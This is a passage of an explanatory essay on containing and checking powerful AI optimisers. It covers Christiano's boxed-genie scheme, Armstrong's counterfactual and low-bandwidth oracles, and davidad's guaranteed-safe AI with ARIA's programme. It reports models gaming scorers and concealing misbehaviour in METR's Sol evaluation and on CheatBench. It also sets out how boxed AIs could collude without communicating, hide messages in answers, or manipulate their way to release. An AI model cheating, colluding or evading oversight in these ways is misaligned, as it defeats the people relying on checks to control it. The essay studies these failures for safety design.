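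The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human working times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR considers none of its three figures robust, and it believes Sol is not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

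The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours comes entirely from how the researchers scored attempts that broke the rules. Nothing would have steered an optimiser given only the higher score away from such attempts, just as nothing steered the office's optimiser away from the workshop.

The evaluation is evidence only that a system under pressure to score well may exploit whatever the scoring leaves out. It does not confirm the whole thought experiment, because Sol is not the kind of planner Veedrac describes. Sol acts in many steps, and METR reports that it also concealed misbehaviour.

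On CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the test, said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the problem. For an optimiser that follows only its formulation, somebody would have to rewrite that instruction as a constraint that a checker can test.

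## Questions with only one acceptable answer, from Christiano's genie to Armstrong's oracles

A checker can reject wrong answers, but it cannot control which correct answer an optimiser returns. If a thousand schedules meet the dispatcher's formulation, a program with a reason to harm her could look for the worst one. She could prevent this by posing the problem so that only one answer is acceptable. Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, worked out a method for this in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a December 2010 forum post. He later withdrew it because of an objection that also affects other plans for using several AI systems.

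### A genie in a bottle

Christiano imagines a genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists together and wants to destroy civilisation. It sits in a bottle and can speak only through a filter its owner controls. The owner can destroy the genie or release it into another world, from which it cannot affect ours. More than anything else, the genie wants to be released rather than destroyed. The owner can also conjure as many new genies as he likes.

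The genie stands for a powerful AI with the wrong goals, and the filter stands for a checker. Christiano suggests replacing release and destruction with a reward button and a punishment button, and using an AI that cares most about which one somebody presses first.

The scheme works only for problems whose answers a computer can check, such as finding a proof. If the filter let through any valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the genie could choose, from countless valid proofs, one that contains a hidden threat. Christiano therefore has the filter withhold the answer and report only whether the genie supplied a valid one, which is a single bit. The filter accepts answers for a fixed period, say ten minutes, and always reports exactly at the end, so that the genie cannot send a message through its timing.

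The owner can still find an answer by asking many genies, each of which gets one question:

1. He asks for an answer one symbol long. If the filter reports "yes", he releases the genie, and otherwise he destroys it.
2. He asks new genies for answers of two symbols, three symbols and so on, until the filter reports "yes".
3. He asks another genie for an answer of that length that starts with 0. If the report is "no", the first symbol must be 1. He fixes the remaining symbols in the same way.

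Suppose that the valid answers are 0110, 1011 and 1100, and that every genie can find all three.

| What the owner asks for | Report | What he knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| an answer of length 1, then 2, then 3 | no, no, no | the answer is longer |
| an answer of length 4 | yes | four symbols |
| one that starts with 0 | yes | 0 _ _ _ |
| one that starts with 00 | no | 0 1 _ _ |
| one that starts with 010 | no | 0 1 1 _ |
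| 0110 | yes | 0 1 1 0 |

The owner has used eight genies, released three and destroyed five. He gets 0110 because it comes first alphabetically among the shortest answers, and no genie influenced which answer he got.

A genie cannot obtain a "yes" without supplying a valid answer, so it can cheat only by withholding one, and the owner destroys any genie that does. Suppose that 1100 contains a harmful message. To get it out, the genie asked for an answer starting with 0 would have to withhold 0110. The next genie, asked for one starting with 10, would have to withhold 1011, and the owner would destroy both genies.

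Only a "yes" therefore comes with evidence. One commenter, Oscar Cunningham, suggested asking for a proof that the answer is the shortest possible. Christiano replied that such a proof would probably be too long to check. The dispatcher had the same difficulty when she wanted to know that no shorter schedule existed. Christiano's scheme uses a threat instead of a proof. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, asked why the owner couldn't just ask for the shortest answer in plain English if the genies were so afraid of him. Christiano answered that the owner can punish only the lies he detects. The scheme doesn't require him to detect any, because he destroys every genie that fails at its task, even if the task was impossible.

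### From two questions per symbol to about 80 in all

The example took eight questions for four symbols. At two questions per symbol, a proof a trillion symbols long would take two trillion questions, or 38 million years at ten minutes each. Christiano also sketched a faster version that needs about 80 questions, or about thirteen hours.

The owner uses about half of these questions to find the length. He first asks for an answer of at most 500 billion symbols, and each report lets him halve the remaining range. Since 2^40 is about a trillion, 40 questions are enough.

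The other half reduce the number of acceptable answers to one. The owner adds random constraints, each satisfied by about half of all possible strings. For example, he could pick some positions at random and toss a coin to decide whether they must contain an even or an odd number of ones. Requiring an odd number of ones in positions one and three rules out 1011. Requiring an even number in positions three and four then rules out 0110, which leaves only 1100. If the second toss had gone the other way, only 0110 would have been left.

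If there are N valid answers, k constraints leave about N / 2^k of them, so the owner needs about log₂ N constraints. There are at most 2^n answers of n symbols, so he needs at most about n constraints. He can find the number by halving the range again, which takes another 40 questions if the answer has a trillion symbols. He then lets one last genie send its whole answer through the filter. This is safe only if a single answer satisfies all the constraints. Christiano wrote in the comments that careful use of the method makes the chance of an error negligible.

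The faster version returns a random answer of the shortest length, while the slower one returns the first in alphabetical order. Neither version lets the genies influence which answer is chosen, provided they give valid answers when they can.

### What the owner gains

The commenter jimrandomh explained that the aim was to remove "all degrees of freedom besides correctness", as the checker already keeps out incorrect information. If one valid proof in a billion contains a dangerous message, a hostile genie that could choose freely would send that one. With random constraints, the chance of getting it is one in a billion, a reduction in risk that would be well worth running the AI 80 times.

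Allowing only one acceptable answer doesn't help if a typical correct answer is harmful. Christiano's example is that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. Similarly, *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* argues that unless the criteria for choosing a possible future are perfect, some terrible futures also satisfy them, and an unconstrained search will find these even if no hostile AI designed them. Asking for the shortest answer can make this worse, because the shortest program that meets a specification leaves out every precaution the specification doesn't require.

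The scheme also needs a filter that the genie cannot trick. One commenter thought that Christiano had merely moved the whole difficulty into the filter, and another argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes an unhackable filter impossible. The theorem implies that no program can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Several others replied that it doesn't prevent a program from checking an existing proof, which is simple. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The objection is therefore weak for mathematics, but nobody has a checker for most plans.

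### Genies that predict one another

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the genies could coordinate without contact. Each could work out that the others were in the same situation, predict what they would do, and settle on an option that stands out to all of them. One commenter's example was the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* describes how one program's choice can matter to another that it never contacts. Two programs that always give the same output for the same input will make the same choice in the same position. A genie that knows it is a copy can therefore treat its decision as settling what every copy does in that position.

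The genies don't need to share a goal either. A commenter called nshepperd imagined genies that want different things, such as paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons. Together they could produce a proof with a hidden message that leads people to build a new AI that would make some of each.

In the example, 1100 can get out only if two genies withhold an answer. Suppose a genie gets 10 points for being released, 0 for being destroyed, and V points if the harmful message spreads. The table shows the first genie's total.

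| | Second genie would hand over 1011 | Second genie would withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| First genie hands over 0110 | 10 | 10 |
| First genie withholds it | 0 | V |

If V is 100, the conspiracy succeeds. The second genie gets its question only if the first has withheld 0110, so when it is asked, it knows the first has done so. It gains 10 points by handing over 1011 and 100 by withholding it. The first genie can predict this and withholds 0110, so the two coordinate without exchanging a message.

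If V is 1, the first genie does better by handing over its answer whatever the second would do. The second also prefers 10 points to 1. Christiano replied to Yudkowsky along these lines, arguing that the genies have nothing to offer one another because each ranks its own release above everything else. He would even have let them talk freely. jimrandomh pointed out that this differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each gain by betraying the other but would both be better off if neither did. Here both genies prefer the outcome in which neither withholds anything.

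Christiano thought it would be far easier to give an AI such preferences than to describe everything humans value. One of his examples was an AI that wants only to produce its first paperclip as soon as possible. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes people already know how to keep an AI's goals stable while it modifies itself. jimrandomh, who had defended the logic of the scheme, doubted that the preferences would hold in practice. A genie might expect that it could undo its punishment after taking over the universe.

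### Why Christiano withdrew the scheme

In April 2012, Wei Dai, who had written about how such agents should make decisions, asked Christiano whether he still believed his reply. The genies might commit to cooperating before looking for a proof, when none of them knew whether it would win or lose.

He referred to his own post *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In it, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and the millionth digit of pi decides which of them controls the universe. If the digit is odd, the paperclip AI is in control, and the universe can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If it is even, the staple AI is in control, and the universe can produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. Before knowing the digit, both AIs would agree that the winner should hand over control, because each would then have an even chance of getting 10^20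 of what it wants instead of 10^10. The digit turns out to be odd, and the staple AI asks the paperclip AI to honour the deal they would have made.

Wei Dai's comment gives no figures for the genies, but we can take some from the example with eight questions. If every genie is honest, the owner releases three of the eight. If they conspire to get 1100 out, he destroys the two that withhold an answer, but two later genies can supply 1100 and go free, so he again releases three in total. A genie that doesn't yet know its question therefore has the same chance of release either way, and the conspiracy also gets the harmful message out. So even a genie that puts its own release first would agree to conspire, provided it decided before learning its question and kept to its decision.

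The numbers are equal partly by coincidence. The owner releases one genie when he finds the length and one for every 0 in the answer, so a conspiracy that led to an answer with more zeros would save more genies.

Christiano bases his defence on each genie's position after it has received its question. At that point, a genie with a valid answer would have to give up its release to keep the deal. It is unclear whether a rational agent would do so. One commenter on Wei Dai's post argued that an AI that knows it has won has no reason to give anything away and that the loser cannot force it to, but then changed position more than once and admitted to being confused. Another argued that a good decision theory should always recommend what an agent would have committed itself to earlier. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes later work, partly by Christiano, on a variant of the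 problem. It produced an idea that "seems to work", but not a settled theory.

The other person who persuaded Christiano, cousin_it, worried about an AI that, like AIXI, considers a very wide range of possible worlds outside its box. It could work out which worlds were likely to contain an AI like itself. It might infer from its own program that humans walk on two legs and run many AIs in boxes, or that aliens near Alpha Centauri have built an AI that could help it. It might conspire with these other AIs, or take some action just as people were about to shut it off.

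An anonymous commenter replied that only an AI with unlimited memory and time could learn so much from its own source code. This is a good reply to the part about aliens, but the genies in the bottle need to know much less. If the owner asks an AI for a proof starting with 10 when it can easily find one starting with 0, the AI has good reason to suspect that other copies exist and that one of them has cheated.

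In one of two notes he added to his post, Christiano compared his argument to one about Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers someone a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would leave the open one. Because the money is already in place, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, yet people who take both usually end up without the million. Christiano did not accept that a rational AI must take both boxes, and he saw that his claim about the genies relied on the same kind of reasoning. He also couldn't rule out that an AI would refrain from pressing its own reward button because it feared that it was in a simulation and that somebody would press the real button only if the simulated AI held back.

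In the other note, Christiano wrote more bluntly, "This scheme doesn't work at all," and referred readers to Wei Dai and cousin_it. He added in a reply to Wei Dai that he had not defined the original problem precisely enough for it to make sense.

The withdrawal means that the argument for the scheme's safety fails, not that real AI systems would conspire. To conspire, they would have to predict one another accurately and all keep to the same bargain without ever having made one. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the choice of a compromise as a problem in its own right, for agents with different values in parts of the universe that cannot affect each other. Today's systems may well be unable to solve it. But Christiano's scheme was supposed to be safe against an AI far more intelligent than its owner, and the owner is badly placed to judge what such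 an AI would find difficult.

### An oracle that earns points only when nobody reads its answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) also assume a worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward if it escapes, and can always find at least one answer that would lead people to release it. They propose two designs that give the oracle no opportunity or no reason to send that answer.

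The *counterfactual oracle* has no reason to care how people react. It writes down its answer, and a random draw then decides what happens. Usually the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally an *erasure* occurs instead. In that case nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the actual outcome and scores the oracle on its accuracy. The reward is

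R = I_E · S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity it is meant to predict, and I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the oracle gets the highest expected score by stating the expected value of F.

Suppose the oracle forecasts a company's profit, and its score is 100 minus the square of the error. If the profit is equally likely to be 2 or 10, a forecast of 6 has an expected score of 84, while a forecast of 2 has one of 68. Now suppose the profit will certainly be 6 if nobody reads the forecast, and that a forecast of 40 would somehow get the oracle released. There is a 1% chance that the forecast is erased before anyone reads it, and the oracle's reward is its score if that happens and zero otherwise, whatever people do after reading the forecast. The expected reward is therefore 1 for a forecast of 6 and about −10.6 for a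 forecast of 40.

The design also avoids self-fulfilling forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with 26 fictional companies whose profits depended partly on the forecasts investors read. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to predict 10.5 for this company, which would then come true.

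They trained a small neural network under the counterfactual rule. Its error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones didn't, because it kept predicting what would have happened without publication. The experiment confirms that a network can learn the intended forecast under this reward formula, but it doesn't test resistance to manipulation, since a network this simple could not plan an escape.

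People sometimes want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle about future risks. If it predicts that a bridge will collapse, people can repair the bridge and make the prediction false. But an investor who wants to know next year's actual profit gets a forecast of 6 when the true figure is 7.8.

Erasures also leave people without answers they needed. They can't simply put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might predict this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Erasures are also the oracle's only source of feedback. If they affect one question in a hundred, a thousand training examples require about a hundred thousand questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world",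 the model that the system uses to choose its answers. Real users can then read every answer, but they have to trust that the system plans within that model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's own main condition is that the oracle must not be able to manipulate the automatic scoring. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that this is hard to guarantee. The oracle must also optimize only for its reward on the current question. If it also optimized for the future rewards of other copies, it would again have an incentive to influence its readers. So this design, like Christiano's, depends on knowing the AI's goal.

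### An oracle that picks from a list

The *low-bandwidth oracle* has no opportunity to send a dangerous answer. People draw up a list of answers they consider safe, and the oracle has to pick one. In the simplest case it can only answer "yes" or "no".

Suppose the list contains five companies, and the oracle has to pick the one whose shares will rise most in a week. Its reward is (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1), where |L| is the length of the list and r is the rank of the company it picked. The oracle therefore gets 1 point for picking the best company, half a point for the third-best and nothing for the worst.

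People can use this oracle without a mechanical checker. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest giving it a list of research projects and asking which is most likely to succeed. People would fund the project it picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick turned out. They could judge this by any standard, even a subjective one. A general optimiser could therefore help with choices that nobody can formalise, as long as people have already listed the options.

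But people read this oracle's answer before they find out whether it was right. If it names a company and investors rush to buy the shares, the answer may come true for that reason alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle says anything. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

The short list also limits how much people can learn, and adding more oracles brings back the problem with the genies. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits and need an answer of ten. They ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each has only 32 messages to choose from, all of them safe, but together they can form 1,024 combinations that nobody has judged. If people can't check either half until they have both, each oracle can supply its part of a dangerous message, and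 both gain when it gets them released. (Drexler's proposal to ask several AI systems for plans has to deal with such collusion too.)

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to check and reward the first oracle's half, and shut that oracle down, before asking the second. Christiano's genies cannot fully meet this condition, because the owner can verify every "yes" immediately but can never verify a "no", and the conspiracy works entirely through false "no" answers.

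Limiting the answers also does little if the limit is badly enforced. In the comments on *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, a reader points out that a person or a program has to check that each output has the permitted form. A human checker will see harmful content before rejecting it, and an AI could exploit flaws in a checking program. The reader concludes that such measures only reduce the probability of harm, but that combining several could still be worthwhile.

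Even if a box can only answer yes or no, and that limit is perfectly enforced, people can still use it to build a fully autonomous agent. Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering*, which comes from Christiano's later work, describes an agent that asks such a box about each of its decisions and then carries out the option the box rates most likely to be best. The agent can produce any message or plan this way, because each can be written as a series of such decisions. Christiano intended this as a way to build a useful agent. With a general optimiser, though, limiting each answer gives little protection if somebody connects the answers to a machine that acts on them with nobody checking them first.

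### What each restriction leaves to ask

Suppose that the dispatcher and some of her acquaintances bring five problems to these systems, and that each system works as its inventors intended.

| Problem | Christiano's genies | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof of a theorem | yes | yes, since a program can score a proof that nobody reads | no, there are too many possible proofs to list |
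| A schedule of at most 300 kilometres | yes | yes, for the same reason | only a choice among schedules that people have prepared |
| Next month's number of parcels | no, since nobody can check it today | yes | yes, from a list of ranges |
| Which of five research projects to fund | no | only forecasts for projects that will go ahead anyway | yes, by comparison with a random project |
| A new plan for safer streets | no | no, since nobody can try out a plan they haven't read | only a choice among plans that people have written |

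None of the designs can safely invent a plan for safer streets, although this is the kind of problem people would most like a superhuman planner to solve. The counterfactual oracle could forecast next year's accidents, and the low-bandwidth oracle could compare the council's proposals, but people would still have to think of those proposals.

Task-directed AI restricts the task itself. Arbital lists several ways to do this, each with a different drawback. A "known-algorithm" AI hardly modifies itself, so people can understand how it works, but it misses out on better methods it might have invented. A "behaviorist genie" has only very limited models of human minds, so it would be bad at manipulating the dispatcher, but presumably also bad at predicting when her customers will be at home. "Mild optimisation" means that the AI doesn't try too hard. If it is asked to paint one car pink, it paints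 one car and stops. A mild optimiser would suit a dispatcher who would accept any schedule under 300 kilometres, but not one who wants the shortest.

A task-directed AI can also ask its users questions before and during its work, which makes vague instructions easier to handle. In a discussion below the entry, one participant objects that people would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision, and that the human work could grow exponentially as decisions come to depend on one another. They would prefer an AI that predicts what people would say and consults them only occasionally. The other participant doubts that such predictions would be reliable enough. An AI that makes a burrito with few side effects, and reports any large ones it expects, might be much easier to build than one that can predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making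 on society.

Restrictions have a further drawback if other people don't accept them. *Superintelligence 13*, a 2014 discussion of ways to limit an AI's abilities, warns that someone less careful may overtake a restricted AI with an unrestricted one. It cites Christiano's scheme to suggest that this might be too pessimistic, since a restricted AI could be almost as useful if people found the right way to question it. Now that the scheme has been withdrawn, the argument has to rest on designs that leave most planning problems to people. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls oracles "not particularly safe", because people can fall for their tricks or come to depend on them, but considers them strictly safer than AI systems that can do more than answer questions.

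## Davidad's plan to have AI guide a solver inside a formal model of the world

The oracle designs gain safety by narrowing what people can ask. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, wants people to still be able to ask broad questions. Under his proposal, an untrusted AI may help find a plan for running a power grid or a supply chain, but people use the plan only if it comes with a proof that it is safe in a mathematical model of the part of the world it affects.

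### An AI that can waste time but cannot prove a falsehood

The proposal relies on algorithms that need clever heuristics to be fast, but not to be correct. One of them is branch and bound, which was used to prove that Helsgaun's tour of Sweden was the shortest. It also works for quantities that vary continuously.

Suppose a heater runs on a battery, and we want to prove that it never receives more than 30 watts. The battery supplies 10 volts when no current flows, and one volt less for every ampere the heater draws. Power is current times voltage, so at a current of I amperes the heater receives I · (10 − I) watts. There are infinitely many possible currents between 0 and 10 amperes, so a program can't test them one by one, but it can bound the power over a whole range at once. If the current is between a and b amperes, the heater draws at most b amperes at no more than 10 − a volts, so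 it receives at most b · (10 − a) watts.

For the full range from 0 to 10 amperes this bound is 100 watts, which is too high to be useful. The program therefore cuts the range into pieces, and a heuristic decides where to cut:

| Current (amperes) | Highest current | Highest voltage | Bound (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 to 4 | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| 4 to 5 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 5 to 6 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
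| 6 to 7 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| 7 to 10 | 10 | 3 | 30 |

No bound exceeds 30, so the proof is complete. A checker only has to confirm that the pieces leave no gap and that the multiplications are right. A poor heuristic that cuts at every tenth of an ampere would prove the same thing, but with a hundred pieces. A malicious one could keep the program from ever finishing by cutting endlessly between 0 and 1 ampere.

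No heuristic can get a false claim past the checker. Suppose the claim is that the heater never receives more than 24 watts, when in fact it receives 25 at 5 amperes and 5 volts. Any piece that includes this point has a highest current of at least 5 amperes and a highest voltage of at least 5 volts. Its bound is the product of the two, so it is at least 25 watts wherever the cuts are, and the claim can't be proved. A finished proof is therefore equally reliable whether the AI that chooses the cuts is brilliant, stupid or hostile.

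This protection is weaker when the program is looking for a plan, because whatever guides the search can influence which acceptable plan it finds first. Unlike Christiano, davidad accepts this influence and relies on the specification to exclude every seriously harmful plan.

### The open agency architecture

Davidad's 2022 *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* separates three jobs that a single AI agent might otherwise do together: learning about the world and what people want, planning, and acting. AI services would draft a formal model of the world for people to review, as programmers review each other's code. Other services would help people express their wishes in the language of the model. The system would then search for a *policy*, a rule that determines what to do in every situation, while a simulator looked for ways the policy could go wrong. Representatives of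 the people affected would bargain over the candidate policies and vote on whether to use the result.

The aim was far more ambitious than running a power grid. Davidad wanted a system that could end the period in which advanced AI might cause a global catastrophe. His plan depended on four assumptions:

- People can build, with AI's help, a model that is accurate enough for this purpose and that human experts understand.
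- There is a set of conditions, also understandable to people, that would make such a catastrophe unlikely if a policy met them all, and some policy can meet them.
- An algorithm can prove that a policy meets the conditions within the model, with AI heuristics that affect only the cost of checking.
- Time limits on what the system pursues can prevent it from fixing the future permanently.

Davidad thought that if any assumption failed, people would notice before deployment, and the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is convincing for the third assumption, because a missing proof is obvious. It is less convincing for the first, because a model that omits something important can look complete, and proofs about it will still succeed.

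Part of his answer is to use ranges of probability instead of single figures. A model might put the chance of a storm between 5 and 20 per cent, and a policy would have to be safe for every value in that range. One commenter explained the idea with a test problem in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without any other large effect on the world. People would build a large set of models that they hope includes one close to reality, and the AI would have to prove that its policy very probably succeeds in all of them. If a hostile AI tried to hide something harmful in its policy, the harm should show up in at least one model, and the proof would fail.

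The commenter also warned that finding such a policy may take an AI as powerful as the ones people are worried about, and that its search would tend to exploit any gap in the theorem. The set of models must also be wide enough to expose tricks but narrow enough for some useful policy to pass. The commenter argued that if this balance is possible, a small example should demonstrate it, and davidad apparently agreed to look for one. Another commenter found the plan far too ambitious and suggested starting with much simpler worlds, which davidad also agreed with.

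### World model, specification and verifier

Two years later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) described a wider family of such proposals. Its seventeen authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A *guaranteed safe* system has three parts in addition to the AI. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces evidence that the AI meets the specification within the model, such as a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

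Each part comes in weaker and stronger versions. A world model can be a trained neural network that nobody understands, a set of cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited, or, at best, a simplification derived from the laws of physics. A specification can cover a few properties that are easy to write down or, in its strongest but unreachable version, everything that people might want. Ordinary testing is a weak verifier because testers may miss an input that causes a disaster.

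Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a specification be one that the AI could, at least in theory, satisfy completely. Once the AI has done so, it gains nothing by optimizing further. The limit of 10,000 paperclips served the same purpose in the office's objective.

They compare testing with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison makes sense for machines whose physics engineers understand, but it doesn't show that an equally good theory of traffic or office politics will be developed.

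### A certificate for an island's battery

Balancing a power grid is one of the more modest applications. A controller must keep supply equal to demand as people switch things on and the wind drops. A realistic model would have to cover how much power customers use, the weather, how quickly each power station can change its output, how much each line can carry, what happens when a line fails, and how late the controller's measurements arrive. It would also have to include the controller itself, which may be a neural network.

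We can see what a certificate would look like on a much simpler grid. An island has a wind farm, a generator and a battery that holds 20 units of energy. Every half-hour the battery gains or loses one unit, except that a full battery stays full when it would otherwise gain. According to the model, the controller runs the generator hard enough that the chance of losing a unit in any half-hour is at most a third, whatever happened earlier. The specification requires a battery that is full at midnight to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of running empty within the next 24 hours.

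The certificate can be a list of risk scores, one for each level of charge. An empty battery has a score of 1, and each extra unit of energy halves the score, so a full battery has a score of 1/2^20, or about one in a million. The proof then goes as follows:

1. If a partly charged battery has a score of s, a loss doubles it to 2s and a gain halves it to s/2. Even if the chance of a loss is a full third, the average afterwards is 1/3 · 2s + 2/3 · s/2 = s. The expected score does not rise.
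2. A full battery cannot gain, so its average score afterwards is 1/3 · 2s + 2/3 · s = 4/3 · s. The expected score can therefore rise by a third of 1/2^20 per half-hour.
3. A day has 48 half-hours, so the expected score rises by at most 16/2^20. Added to the initial score, this makes at most 17/2^20.
4. We leave the score at 1 once the battery has run empty. Since no score is ever negative, the chance of running empty cannot exceed the expected score at the end of the day. It is at most 17/2^20, or about 1 in 62,000.

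The specification is met, and a checker needs only about twenty comparisons to confirm it. On a complicated grid, an AI might have to search for a long time to find suitable scores, but unsuitable ones would fail the check. Ranges of probability are useful because nobody has to know the exact chance of a loss. The same scores work for any value up to a third.

Except at full charge, the score is what mathematicians call a *supermartingale*, a quantity that never rises on average. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds ambitious research, and davidad joined it to turn his proposal into a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes work on supermartingale certificates at the University of Birmingham.

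### What the programme has built, and how it changed course

Under the original thesis of early 2024, researchers would show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build political agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified "gatekeeper". According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams had funding in April 2025 to develop methods for safety-critical uses. Two months later, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), ARIA advertised £18 million for a single organisation to train AI for the programme.

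ARIA never awarded that money for its original purpose. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. He had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose no applicant, so ARIA stopped the selection and put more effort into the software for writing and checking models and proofs. His new idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

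In 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. By the end of April, davidad had become the programme's technical adviser and handed the lead to Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, says the focus changed both because AI was progressing quickly and because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Agreement matters because a gatekeeper can't protect people from an AI whose owner doesn't use one. The programme now aims to make society harder to attack and ends in late 2027.

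By December 2026 the programme had a budget of £59 million, of which £22 million was for eight cybersecurity projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. For an earlier project on the supply of medicines, a team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how supply chains work. ARIA reports no measured savings or safety improvements from this or any other project. The programme has so far produced theory, software and plans, but no evidence that an AI-controlled grid or supply chain works better or more safely with a certificate.

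Ammann cites better evidence from software. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a manned helicopter. That supports the value of proofs about programs, whose rules people have written, but a grid controller also depends on the weather and on what customers do.

### When the model is wrong

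The most serious objection is that a certificate is only as reliable as the model. If the heater's battery loses half a volt per ampere instead of one, the heater can receive up to 50 watts. The proof that it never receives more than 30 is valid only for a battery that loses one volt per ampere. In the island example, if losses are as likely as gains on a cold, windless day, the chance of running empty is about 1 in 170, more than 350 times the certified limit.

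This has already happened to verified computers. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out. They propose extending the proofs to cover the chips and sensors, which means modelling those as well.

They also reply to the broader objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They first propose including the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is certain to be safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n after n steps. This is correct, but it can greatly weaken the guarantee. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee for the island's 48 half-hour steps allows a failure on about one day in 200, so the certificate's 1 in 62,000 hardly matters. Someone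 also has to estimate ε, which is hardest for failures nobody has thought of.

Their second answer is that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models are possible. However, such an AI needs to predict only what its own plan depends on, and nobody else has to understand its predictions, while a safety proof needs a model that covers every relevant kind of harm and that people can audit. Their third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage if people read the assumptions and not just the final number.

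Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest listing what people might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving that the plan is safe in every case. This should work for electricity, where a controller can prepare for any demand between, say, 30 and 60 megawatts. It works badly for the dispatcher's streets. If drivers in the model may swerve onto the pavement at any moment, no traffic plan can be proved safe. To rule out swerving, somebody would have to decide to ignore an accident that does occur.

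Biology poses a different difficulty, because a drug designer could not work out from even a perfect theory of physics whether a molecule is poisonous. That also depends on facts about human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues would infer these facts from data and leave a wide margin for what remains unknown. Their outline of a verified medical adviser simply lists "a model of the human body" among its parts. If the margin is wide enough to cover the real uncertainty, the adviser may be able to recommend very few treatments.

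Proofs may also take too long. The heater example had one varying quantity, with its range cut into six pieces. A model with 30 such quantities, each cut into six pieces, would have 6^30 combinations, or about 2 × 10^23. Good heuristics can rule out many combinations at once, and engineers can prove things about parts of a system separately and then combine the results. Ammann accepts that a direct proof for a neural network controlling a grid may be infeasible. She hopes that AI systems can instead learn to produce certificates like the risk scores, which are much easier to check than to find. These methods may still fail on the worst inputs, but the plan doesn't require them to succeed every time. If a proof takes too long, operators who are willing to wait can keep using their existing controller.

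### What cheaper proofs leave to people

Proofs take far less work to produce than when davidad made his proposal. Before, they took so much work that even careful engineers could rarely use them. In CompCert, a translator of computer programs that its developers proved correct, the proofs are eight times as long as the translator itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). In 2026 Anthropic's Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The company had expected the work to take several years, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

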